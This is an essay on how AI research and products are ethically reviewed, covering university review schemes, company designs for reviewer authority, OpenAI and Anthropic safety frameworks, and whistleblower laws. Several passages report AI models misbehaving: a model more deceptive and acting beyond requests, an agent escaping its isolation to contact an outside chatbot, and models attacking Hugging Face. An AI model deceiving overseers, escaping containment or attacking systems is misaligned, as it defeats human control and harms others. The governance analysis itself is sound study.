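The University of Oxford began reconsidering its ethics review of AI research in 2023. In March 2024 its central research ethics committee and a university network on AI in health held a half-day workshop for committee members and researchers from fields including medicine, computer science, law and philosophy. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

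The participants generally thought that AI did not need a separate system of ethics review. Some feared that committees would treat every project that used AI as high-risk, even one that used a model to turn research findings into art. They also doubted that the current system could keep up with projects that change quickly, since researchers may switch to a better AI technique between getting approval and starting work.

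Their recommendations included criteria for high- and low-risk AI research, training for committee members, a panel of specialist advisers, and a register of AI studies. They also proposed trying "rolling review" for projects likely to change during their lifetime. By the time the article came out in December 2025, Oxford was setting up the panel and the register, and monitoring AI applications to see whether rolling review would be useful.

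With rolling review, the Zurich committee might have seen the project again after the first few weeks and learned about the personalised arguments while it could still comment on them. But the PI would have had to mention the change, and could still have ignored the committee's response. None of the seven recommendations from the Oxford workshop covers a researcher who disregards the committee, which isn't surprising because the workshop was about how to assess AI.

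The participants made the least progress on harm to society and the environment. They wondered how a committee could decide, for example, whether a cancer project deserved more computing power than one in the arts. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and bodies that control access to data might be better able to judge some of these effects. Stanford University had been trying a similar approach since 2020.

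### Stanford's condition on grants

Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi, David Magnus and other Stanford scholars created the Ethics and Society Review to consider harms to society that fall outside an IRB's remit. They describe it in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) as "a requirement to access funding". It first applied to grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They wanted researchers to think about harm before settling on their data, models and partners, since reviews of finished papers come too late to change much.

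A team applying for a grant adds a short statement to its proposal, naming the main risks to society and explaining how it will reduce them. The institute first chooses proposals on their merits. A panel of academics from different fields then reads the successful teams' statements. The panel may be satisfied at once, or it may send back questions and suggestions, to which the PI replies in writing, sometimes after a conversation. The institute releases the money once the panel reports that it is satisfied.

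If the PI with the depression model applied, the Stanford panel could ask who might use the model and whether it works equally well for people who write in a second language. The PI might agree to test it on more groups or to release it only to health researchers, and these commitments would become part of the project before it collected any posts. An IRB might have no human subjects to consider, and would have to disregard the insurers in any case.

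In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked just under a third of the teams seeking smaller grants to respond to its concerns, and eventually cleared every project. Common worries were harm to minority groups, misuse of the technology, unrepresentative data, and plans that left out the people the research would affect. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford has since extended the review to other internal grants, including some outside AI.

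Knight and colleagues call the early evaluation positive, which is fair, but it measured only what researchers said about their plans. The people who designed the process also ran the survey, and the respondents were hoping for further grants from the same university. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review, or checked years later whether fewer people came to harm. If a process clears every proposal, that might be because it is very good at improving them or because its reviewers are reluctant to refuse any.

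### Whether money binds a PI better than advice

A PI can thank an advisory committee and carry on, as the Zurich team did. If a grant depends on the committee's approval, the PI at least has to respond to its concerns. An experienced applicant knows which risks a panel likes to read about and which remedies sound convincing, and could write a persuasive statement without changing the research. But the promises are still in writing, and a student or colleague can point to them later.

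The review panel's leverage over a PI weakens once the PI has the money. At Stanford, the review comes before the project starts, and the PI can then change the model or find new partners unless someone checks. The funder could hold back part of the grant until the panel had reviewed the project's progress. This would be inconvenient for a PI who has to pay salaries every month, and a late payment might hurt students first, so it would make most sense for riskier projects.

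The panel's power over a PI also depends on what other funding the PI can get. A small university grant gives the panel little power if a technology company would provide the same sum. Federal funders have much more power, because few university laboratories can do without them and they can take a PI's past conduct into account. Even so, federal money did not protect the ethicists in the two biomedical consortia. The funders there had made further payment conditional on data collection, so the PIs collected data. An ethics condition would need to be just as definite, such as requiring the community council to meet before the first patient's records arrive.

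So control of funding probably constrains a PI more than advice does, at least until the project begins, though nobody has tested the two against each other. It would not have constrained Facebook, which paid for its own experiment, and it would have affected the Linux project only if the funder had asked about risks to people whom Lu did not regard as subjects. It might have worked best in Zurich, where a funder who wouldn't pay until the researchers agreed to follow Reddit's rules could have stopped the experiment in April 2024 or made them find a forum willing to take part.

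## Organisational designs that make reviewers harder to overrule

A funder can refuse to pay a principal investigator who ignores an ethics panel, but a technology company mostly pays for its own projects, so its reviewers have only as much authority as the company gives them. The company can ask reviewers for advice, require leaders to write down their reasons for rejecting it, let reviewers appeal to the board of directors, or let them block a launch.

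### The chatbot under four designs

Suppose the three reviewers of the companion chatbot have read the logs of the pilot with teenagers and still want the company to bar under-18s and stop the bot from messaging absent users. The chief executive wants to launch on 1 June without either change.

If the review is only advisory, the executive can read the finding and launch anyway. She can't later say that nobody told her about the teenagers, but a more careful leader would avoid being told by making sure the finding went no further than the head of product.

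The company could instead let her overrule the reviewers only after she has written down her reasons and signed them. Suppose she writes that 4% of the pilot's users were under 18, and that she will switch off the messages if the share passes 10%. Anyone who reads this in September can check the share. Writing down her reasons might also change her mind, because some arguments that work in a meeting look weak in a signed document. But she could write that "the benefits outweigh the risks", which nobody can check. She could also have the head of product sign instead, or send the memo through the company's lawyers so that legal privilege keeps almost everyone from reading it. The rule would work better if it required specific reasons, gave the reviewers a copy and set a date to review the decision.

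A right of appeal lets the reviewers take their finding to the directors while the launch waits for an answer, so the chief executive no longer has the last word on her own decision. If the launch doesn't wait, she can let the appeal run past 1 June. Even if it does, she can call the directors before the reviewers do, and in a company of ninety people the board may consist of her and two investors. The reviewers would also be appealing against someone who can dismiss them, so they would probably save appeals for the worst cases.

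Under binding refusal, the company can't release the bot until the reviewers approve it. The company could enforce this in its software by requiring engineers to enter a code from the reviewers before publishing the bot. The chief executive can't ignore a refusal or wait for it to lapse, but she can classify the bot as entertainment to keep it out of review, or replace a reviewer. She can also get approval for a version without the messages and add them in July as a minor update. Officials at a US university can't approve research that its IRB has not approved, but the Minnesota researchers still ran their Linux experiment without asking the IRB first.

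Binding power may also make reviewers timid. An objection that blocks a launch is much harder to raise than one the chief executive can dismiss, so reviewers who want to keep their jobs may approve a product they would have advised against if their role were only advisory.

A leader who can't reject a finding has a lot to gain from deciding which projects go to review and who reviews them. A company that wants binding refusal to work has to take those decisions away from her too. For example, the directors could appoint reviewers for fixed terms, and the reviewers could decide which projects the rule covers. The company could also vary the design by project, giving reviewers a binding refusal over products that children will use and asking leaders for written reasons when they overrule reviewers on anything else.

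### Written waivers in the US government

US federal agencies have a version of the written-reasons design. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees the agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must, among other things, test such a system before using it, assess its impact and give people a way to appeal.

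An agency's chief AI officer may waive one of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency therefore has no obvious grounds for skipping the impact assessment of a fraud-detection system just because the project is behind schedule. Agencies must also track their waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary.

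The grounds for a waiver are loose enough, though, that a determined official could describe most operations as critical. The chief AI officer, who signs the waiver, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and so may be the person who most wants the system. An agency also doesn't need a waiver if it concludes that its system is not high-impact.

Written waivers can also pile up. After the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Many were probably unavoidable, because NASA couldn't redesign an old spacecraft. But a manager who has signed hundreds of waivers is unlikely to hesitate over the next one. If waivers expired, somebody would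 at least have to review each one again.

### Ethics boards and internal audit

Schuett and colleagues identify five questions for a company setting up a review board: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. They offer options for each without recommending a single design. The answers depend on one another. For example, a board with a binding veto but no staff of its own can only judge the evidence that the company chooses to send.

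In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett applied to AI a model that banks and many other companies already use. In the chatbot company, the product team would be the first line, because it creates the risk and has to manage it day to day. The three reviewers would be the second line, setting standards and checking the product team's work. An internal auditor would be the third, checking whether the whole arrangement works and reporting to the directors, not to the chief executive.

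The auditor would not decide whether the bot launches, but after reading a year's files might notice that the pilot logs took nine days to arrive, or that every finding became milder between the first draft and the last. Stalling and diluting are easier to see across thirty projects than in one. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that an internal auditor could also give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and be a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that internal audit adds friction and that senior management can capture it.

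Capture of reviewers by the people they review seems to be common. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Of these, 55% said someone had told them at least once to leave an important finding out of a report, and 49% said someone had told them not to audit a high-risk area. The survey relies on the auditors' own accounts and doesn't show how often they obeyed, and some of the instructions may have been justified. But these auditors had professional standards and, in many cases, direct access to the board, both of which ethics reviewers at AI companies often lack.

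A direct line to the board can backfire. Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose published an experiment in 2010 in which experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. Some were to report to management and others to the board's audit committee. The auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, and those reporting to the committee gave lower estimates of the risk. They may have expected the directors to overreact, or their own managers to resent the report. Ethics reviewers might behave differently, since the experiment concerned fraud and an imaginary employer, but it suggests that people who appeal to the board need some protection.

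Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security" before the financial crisis. It found that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people making the money. This was a judgement by legislators after the crisis, and nobody can test what would have happened without the model. Still, ethics staff at technology companies told Ali and colleagues that they had almost exactly the same problem with product managers.

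### Letting people on the project stop the work

Hundt and colleagues' process lets the people taking part in a project halt the work when they see a serious problem. The team also logs its decisions and scores the project on a scale from −2 to 2.

Each Scrum cycle ends with a demonstration and a discussion of how to do better, so participants have regular chances to object long before launch. Hundt and colleagues think this matters because abandoning a product after years of development costs far more than questioning its premise at the start. They give the example of an experiment in which a robot picked out "criminals" and "doctors" from pictures of faces. They think the robot should have refused the task, and that better training data would not have made the task acceptable. A reviewer who sees only the finished robot is likely to end up discussing its error rates instead of whether it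 should have been built.

The right to halt could have worked for the chatbot in the first month of the pilot, when the launch date was still months away and nobody had mentioned it to investors. Suppose a youth worker who advises the team asks for a halt after hearing that a fifteen-year-old boy has stopped going to football practice. The team switches off the messages while it checks whether other teenagers have done the same.

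Averaging the scores can hide disagreement. If the product team rates the bot's effect on teenagers at 1 and the youth worker rates it at −2, the average is −0.5, which looks like a small problem. The team should record both scores and the reasons for them. It should also keep a decision log. If the head of product overrules the halt, the log can show who did it and what they knew, provided that somebody else keeps it.

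Fast cycles don't suit every project. Hundt and colleagues cite earlier work in which rapid software changes disrupted some vulnerable users, and in which the conditions of IRB approval required teams to limit changes after a certain stage. Powerful people can also override the halt, so it works only while leaders tolerate it. Stopping early has a modest advantage here, because leaders will probably tolerate short pauses more readily than one long delay just before launch.

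### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's written rules combine advice, written reasons and review by the board. Under its April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a model and can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest further safeguards or different launch conditions. The group must make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If its members disagree, the chair, whom leadership appoints, decides for the group.

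The chief executive or a delegate then decides, though the board can reverse the decision and its Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release. Appendix B doesn't explicitly give the advisory group the right to take a rejected recommendation to the board, and it doesn't require leadership to tell the board about the rejection. An employee who thinks the company is breaking the framework can use its procedure for raising concerns, but that wouldn't obviously help here, because a chief executive who rejects the group's advice is following the framework.

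OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds a requirement for written reasons. The company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, and notes foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. The conditions are more valuable than the justification because colleagues can later check whether they have occurred, while a leader can always find something to say in favour of a launch. OpenAI doesn't say that leadership must answer each of the advisory group's objections, though doing so would make the document more useful, if harder to write.

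Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the teams testing a model reported to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy. Those two decided whether the model's safeguards were good enough for release. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either body's approval. Version 3.0, from February 2026, keeps both roles.

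Requiring a second signature helps if the signatory can safely refuse. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is one of the company's founders, so a chief executive would find him harder to push aside than a junior reviewer. He also has a founder's interest in the company's success. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot reverse a release itself, but it is entitled to choose a majority of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This power is strong but slow to use, so it would be of little help in the week before a launch.

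### The decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in tests the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for instructions.

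It is less clear who decided to hold back the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company. Jain's explanation doesn't show that she had the authority to stop the launch. Under Appendix B, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he designated. The advisory group may have advised against the release and Altman may have agreed, or he may already have wanted to hold the model back. The directors' committee could also have asked for a delay, as it had before.

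If Altman accepted unwelcome advice, that is good evidence that advisory review can work at OpenAI, at least in a month when its escaped models were attracting worldwide attention. If he had already made up his mind, his decision didn't test the reviewers' authority. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the group's recommendation with its date.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. That objection would apply even if OpenAI's reviewers had a binding veto, since they would still be employees. But someone inside the company has to run the tests and notice the deception before anyone outside can act, so internal review would also matter under a licensing system.

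OpenAI also announced new guidelines for training on the day it confirmed the hold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on a framework to make the practice official. For the Astra models, OpenAI had already introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before wider use by its staff. "Mandatory" means that the tests must happen, but it doesn't specify who may let a model through after a bad result.

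### OpenAI's reviews of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI described a more general system, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Both reviews cover the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the directors' committee oversees the process. OpenAI made these changes itself after its models attacked Hugging Face.

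The earlier review lets reviewers object while a model is still in the laboratory. This is a real improvement, because OpenAI's staff models can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. But "may check" is weak wording, because it allows the advisory group to look at a decision without requiring anyone to wait for the group to do so.

The advisory group only makes recommendations on releases, but it seems to have the final say on whether OpenAI publishes an incident in which a safeguard failed. Any employee can propose publishing such an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the group decides.

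OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model once somebody decides to. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company has since built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers have not written a stop function into their own programs.

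The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, but an engineer who has to find a vice president first may take most of an afternoon. The Control Room would be more useful with something like Hundt and colleagues' right to halt, so that whoever is watching the alarm at night could order a halt without asking permission. OpenAI would lose some computing time to false alarms.

The frontier models stop if the Control Room stops working, and a similar rule would suit review boards. OpenAI's release rules, by contrast, allow leadership to decide without the advisory group. A company could instead forbid launches without review and appoint substitutes for absent reviewers.

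### What happened in banks and at NASA

Banks have had something close to binding review for their mathematical models. In 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told them to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective and informed people who can get changes made. According to the guidance, this depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence, and a bank's validators should have some independence from the people who build and use a model.

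JPMorgan Chase had validators reviewing its risk models when its investment office asked for a new way of estimating how much its credit trades might lose in a day. In January 2012 they approved the new model, which relied on someone copying figures into spreadsheets by hand. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office's estimated risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which helped bring the office back under its risk limit. The trades later lost more than $6 billion. JPMorgan investigated and found that the office had pressed the validators to hurry. It also found some evidence that they had done so, and said this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

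The validators could have refused, but the traders got what they wanted by putting them under time pressure, as the head of product might do with the chatbot's reviewers. The model didn't cause the whole loss, since the traders also took very large positions and ignored other warnings. But the case suggests that reviewers who have the power to refuse should also be able to set the timetable.

NASA tried to protect its reviewers from schedule pressure. During Columbia's last flight, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. The accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers of them, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, who work alongside each project but do not report to its manager.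 If one of them disagrees with the manager, the dispute can go up to the head of the agency.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared the shuttle Discovery not ready to fly because foam might again break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their objections but publicly overruled them and approved the launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station, and that a delay would put later flights under more pressure. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew had a refuge, so they recorded their dissent but did not try to block the flight, which ended safely.

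Griffin overruled his reviewers about as well as a leader can, though the safe landing doesn't prove that he was right. He heard the objection from the reviewers themselves, gave a reason they could assess, put his name to the decision and left their dissent on the record. In the case of Google's Bard, by contrast, senior leaders may never have learned that the reviewers wanted to wait.

NASA also requires the people who will take a safety risk to agree to it, which on the shuttle meant the astronauts. Similarly, Hundt and colleagues would give affected people a majority on the governing committee. Getting this agreement is harder with a chatbot, because a company can't ask several million teenagers, and a few representatives may not speak for the rest.

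Neither banking nor spaceflight provides a controlled comparison. Failures are also easier to notice at banks and space agencies than at AI companies. A bankrupt trading desk or a lost spacecraft is obvious, but a chatbot could make teenagers slightly lonelier for years before anyone was sure of it.

### When a leader should overrule reviewers

There is a good argument against giving reviewers the last word. The chief executive answers to the directors, the courts and sometimes the press, but few people outside the company could name its reviewers. Reviewers who can stop a product therefore have power without much accountability. They also tend to see one side of the decision, because they are blamed for a harmful chatbot they approved but don't hear from the lonely people a rejected one would have helped.

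Reviewers also make mistakes, and even good ones will block many harmless projects. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 projects are harmful, and the reviewers block 8 of those and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Catching 80% of the harmful projects and letting through 90% of the harmless ones is a respectable record. But 9 of the 17 blocked projects are harmless, so a chief executive could truthfully say that the reviewers are wrong more often than right when they block a project.

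She might conclude that she should overrule them freely. The table compares several ways of overruling them, with each harmless launch counted as a gain of 1 and each harmful launch as a loss of either 5 or 20.

| Who has the last word | Harmful launches | Harmless launches | Net value if a harm costs 5 | Net value if a harm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 10 | 90 | 40 | −110 |
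| Reviewers, always | 2 | 81 | 71 | 41 |
| Leader overrules half the refusals at random | 6 | 85.5 | 55.5 | −34.5 |
| Leader overrules with better information | 3 | 88 | 73 | 28 |
| Same information, but the leader gains from launches | 8 | 90 | 50 | −70 |

If she tosses a coin to decide whether to overrule each refusal, she releases on average 4.5 harmless projects and 4 harmful ones. This makes sense only if losing a harmless project is almost as bad as launching a harmful one. So the reviewers' poor-looking record on refusals is no reason to ignore them. Nearly half of the projects they refused are harmful, compared with one in ten of all the projects they reviewed.

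In the fourth row, the leader has better information. She can tell most of the reviewers' mistakes from their good calls, and releases 7 harmless projects and 1 harmful one. She might know that engineers have fixed a fault since the review, or that a competitor's nearly identical product has done no damage. If the harm from one project is 5 times the benefit of a harmless one, the company does slightly better than it would by always obeying the reviewers. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, the company does worse, because the harmful project outweighs the seven harmless ones. The break-even point is 7 times. This supports making the reviewers' veto binding for products that could cause very serious harm, and letting leaders overrule it for products that could only annoy people.

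Her information has to be quite strong to justify releasing a refused project. If a harm counts as a loss of 5, she should release a project only when she thinks the chance of harm is below one in six. The chance for a refused project starts at 8 in 17, so she needs evidence that is about four and a half times as likely to turn up if the project is harmless as if it is harmful. If a harm counts as a loss of 20, the evidence has to be nearly eighteen times as likely. "Most of our products are fine" doesn't help, because the reviewers' record already allows for that.

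Leaders can also overestimate what they know, even when few people could be better informed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in Constantin's report that the model that broke out of the company's testing environment was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

In the last row of the table, the leader is equally well informed but has a different reason to launch. The leader is now the head of product, who gets a bonus on launch day, long before any harm appears. A harmless launch is worth 1 to the head of product, and a harmful one is worth −0.5, since most of the damage falls on teenagers and their parents. The head of product therefore gains by overruling the reviewers whenever the chance of harm is below two in three, instead of one in six. As a result, all 9 harmless projects and 6 of the 8 harmful ones are released, and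 more information about the projects would not make the decisions much better for anyone else.

The figures are invented, and real reviewers don't know their own error rates, but the example suggests asking what the leader knows that the reviewers don't, and what the leader loses if the reviewers were right. Griffin could answer both questions in 2006. The head of product would lose little if the reviewers were right. The company could change that by holding back the bonus for a year and cancelling it if the harm the reviewers identified occurs. It would also have to judge the reviewers by unnecessary refusals as well as missed harms, or they would soon learn to refuse everything.

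## Legal protection and outside scrutiny

A company can take away its reviewers' veto at the next reorganisation, but its chief executive can't repeal a law. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently passed several laws relevant to internal review. Some protect employees who report a danger, and others require AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois will also require outside audits of developers.

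### Whom California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does.

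A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This describes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a server engineer who happens to notice that an AI agent has left its testing environment. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

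The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

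A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The act does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so it offers little protection for what an employee tells a group like METR, which was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

If the company dismisses her, she can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Outsiders struggled to judge the dismissals at Google and OpenAI, and a lawsuit like this would help because the company would need to produce evidence it normally keeps private. A judge can also issue a temporary order before the trial, and must consider whether the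 dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025) criticizes the act's whistleblower terms but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights. The channel lets reviewers reach the board without going through the chief executive. But a report filed in April might not reach the directors until late June, after a launch on 1 June, and it is hard to stay anonymous on a team of three.

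Employees outside the covered group can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. An employer who retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

### The European directive and a US bill

The European Union protects many more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former employees. From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act.

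A whistleblower in Europe can report to her employer or directly to the authorities. She can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. If the employer acts against her, it has to prove that the action was properly justified. Compensation depends on national law.

In Europe, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and respond to a report within three months. The company with the companion chatbot has 90 employees, so it would need a channel if it were in Europe, but its head of product could still launch the bot before the response was due.

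In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. It does not appear to have become law. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report concerns to federal authorities, Congress or their superiors. Workers whose employers retaliated could get their jobs back with double back pay.

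### Lawful conduct that staff think is dangerous

Most of the overrides in the earlier cases were probably legal. Axon's chief executive was free to ignore his ethics board, and OpenAI's chief executive may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaking the company's rules. Whistleblower law may not protect an employee who reports such a decision, because she has not reported a violation.

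Suppose one of the chatbot company's reviewers tells California's attorney general that the bot is making teenagers lonelier. SB 53 doesn't protect her, because the company is too small to have trained a frontier model and loneliness is not a catastrophic risk. The general whistleblower law protects her only if she reasonably believes the company has broken a law or regulation. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots requires operators to remind known minors to take a break every three hours, so she would be safer reporting missing reminders than reporting loneliness.

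New York's general whistleblower law would protect her better. It covers practices that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not they are illegal, and it includes many independent contractors. Grassley's bill has a similar provision for AI. The EU directive also goes slightly beyond illegal acts, covering conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule.

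Employers can reasonably object that a broad protection would let any reviewer who lost an argument take it to the government and then become very hard to fire. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent this, but they also leave reviewers unsure whether their evidence is strong enough. A reviewer who has seen three months of chatbot logs might have a good case, while one who has only heard about the logs from a colleague probably does not.

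SB 53's whistleblower section protects only employees, so it doesn't cover contractors. This is a serious gap because developers often hire outside specialists to attack their models before release. The section also doesn't cover a university researcher who works with a developer's model under an agreement.

A different federal law applies in American universities. It protects employees of organisations with federal grants if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with the grant. The doctoral student who fell behind on reading the lonely students' conversations might qualify if the university employs her and the money is federal. She could report the danger to the funding agency or a university official responsible for investigating. Although no law can make the PI write her a strong reference, she would have a legal claim if the PI ended her job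 in retaliation.

### When a published promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, so a whistleblower or campaign group has to persuade that office to act.

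The change also helps employees, because each promise a company makes in its framework adds to what its staff can safely report. If the company promises that outsiders will test a model before release and the chief executive skips the tests, a covered employee can report this as a breach of the act without having to show that anyone was in danger.

SB 53 still lets the company decide what its framework promises. The framework must address certain topics, including how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not prevent the chief executive from making that decision. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to leadership, so a chief executive would not breach SB 53 just by overruling the advisory group. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

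New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as organised around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

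Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state required when the governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California requires a developer to say how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved with each new model, but a developer could presumably comply by reporting that it used none. An annual audit is too slow to stop a particular launch, but it could reveal that a company had repeatedly classified risky products in a category that avoided review.

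The attack on Hugging Face exposed another limit of California's SB 53. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore break into another company without creating a duty to report under SB 53.

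Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the broader bill he vetoed in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 and said the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). Stricter rules might cost OpenAI less than they would cost a smaller competitor, but that alone is not a reason to reject the request.

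### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, published an analysis accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) does not mention a formal complaint to the state.

The accusation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which the company wrote to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework describes tiers of severity within four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

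OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices met the legal requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The wording gives OpenAI a partial defence. OpenAI promises to make "details of these assessments" public when it launches a model, but doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A court might decide that OpenAI didn't break a promise by omitting the numbers.

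The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, by the time a model launches, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI never assessed whether Astra might evade control, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it made the assessment but published no summary, it broke the act more directly. OpenAI could answer that it published the substance under another name, since its safety overview for Astra reports that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessor to get round controls or take other destructive actions. That comparison is relevant, but it doesn't show how high the risk is.

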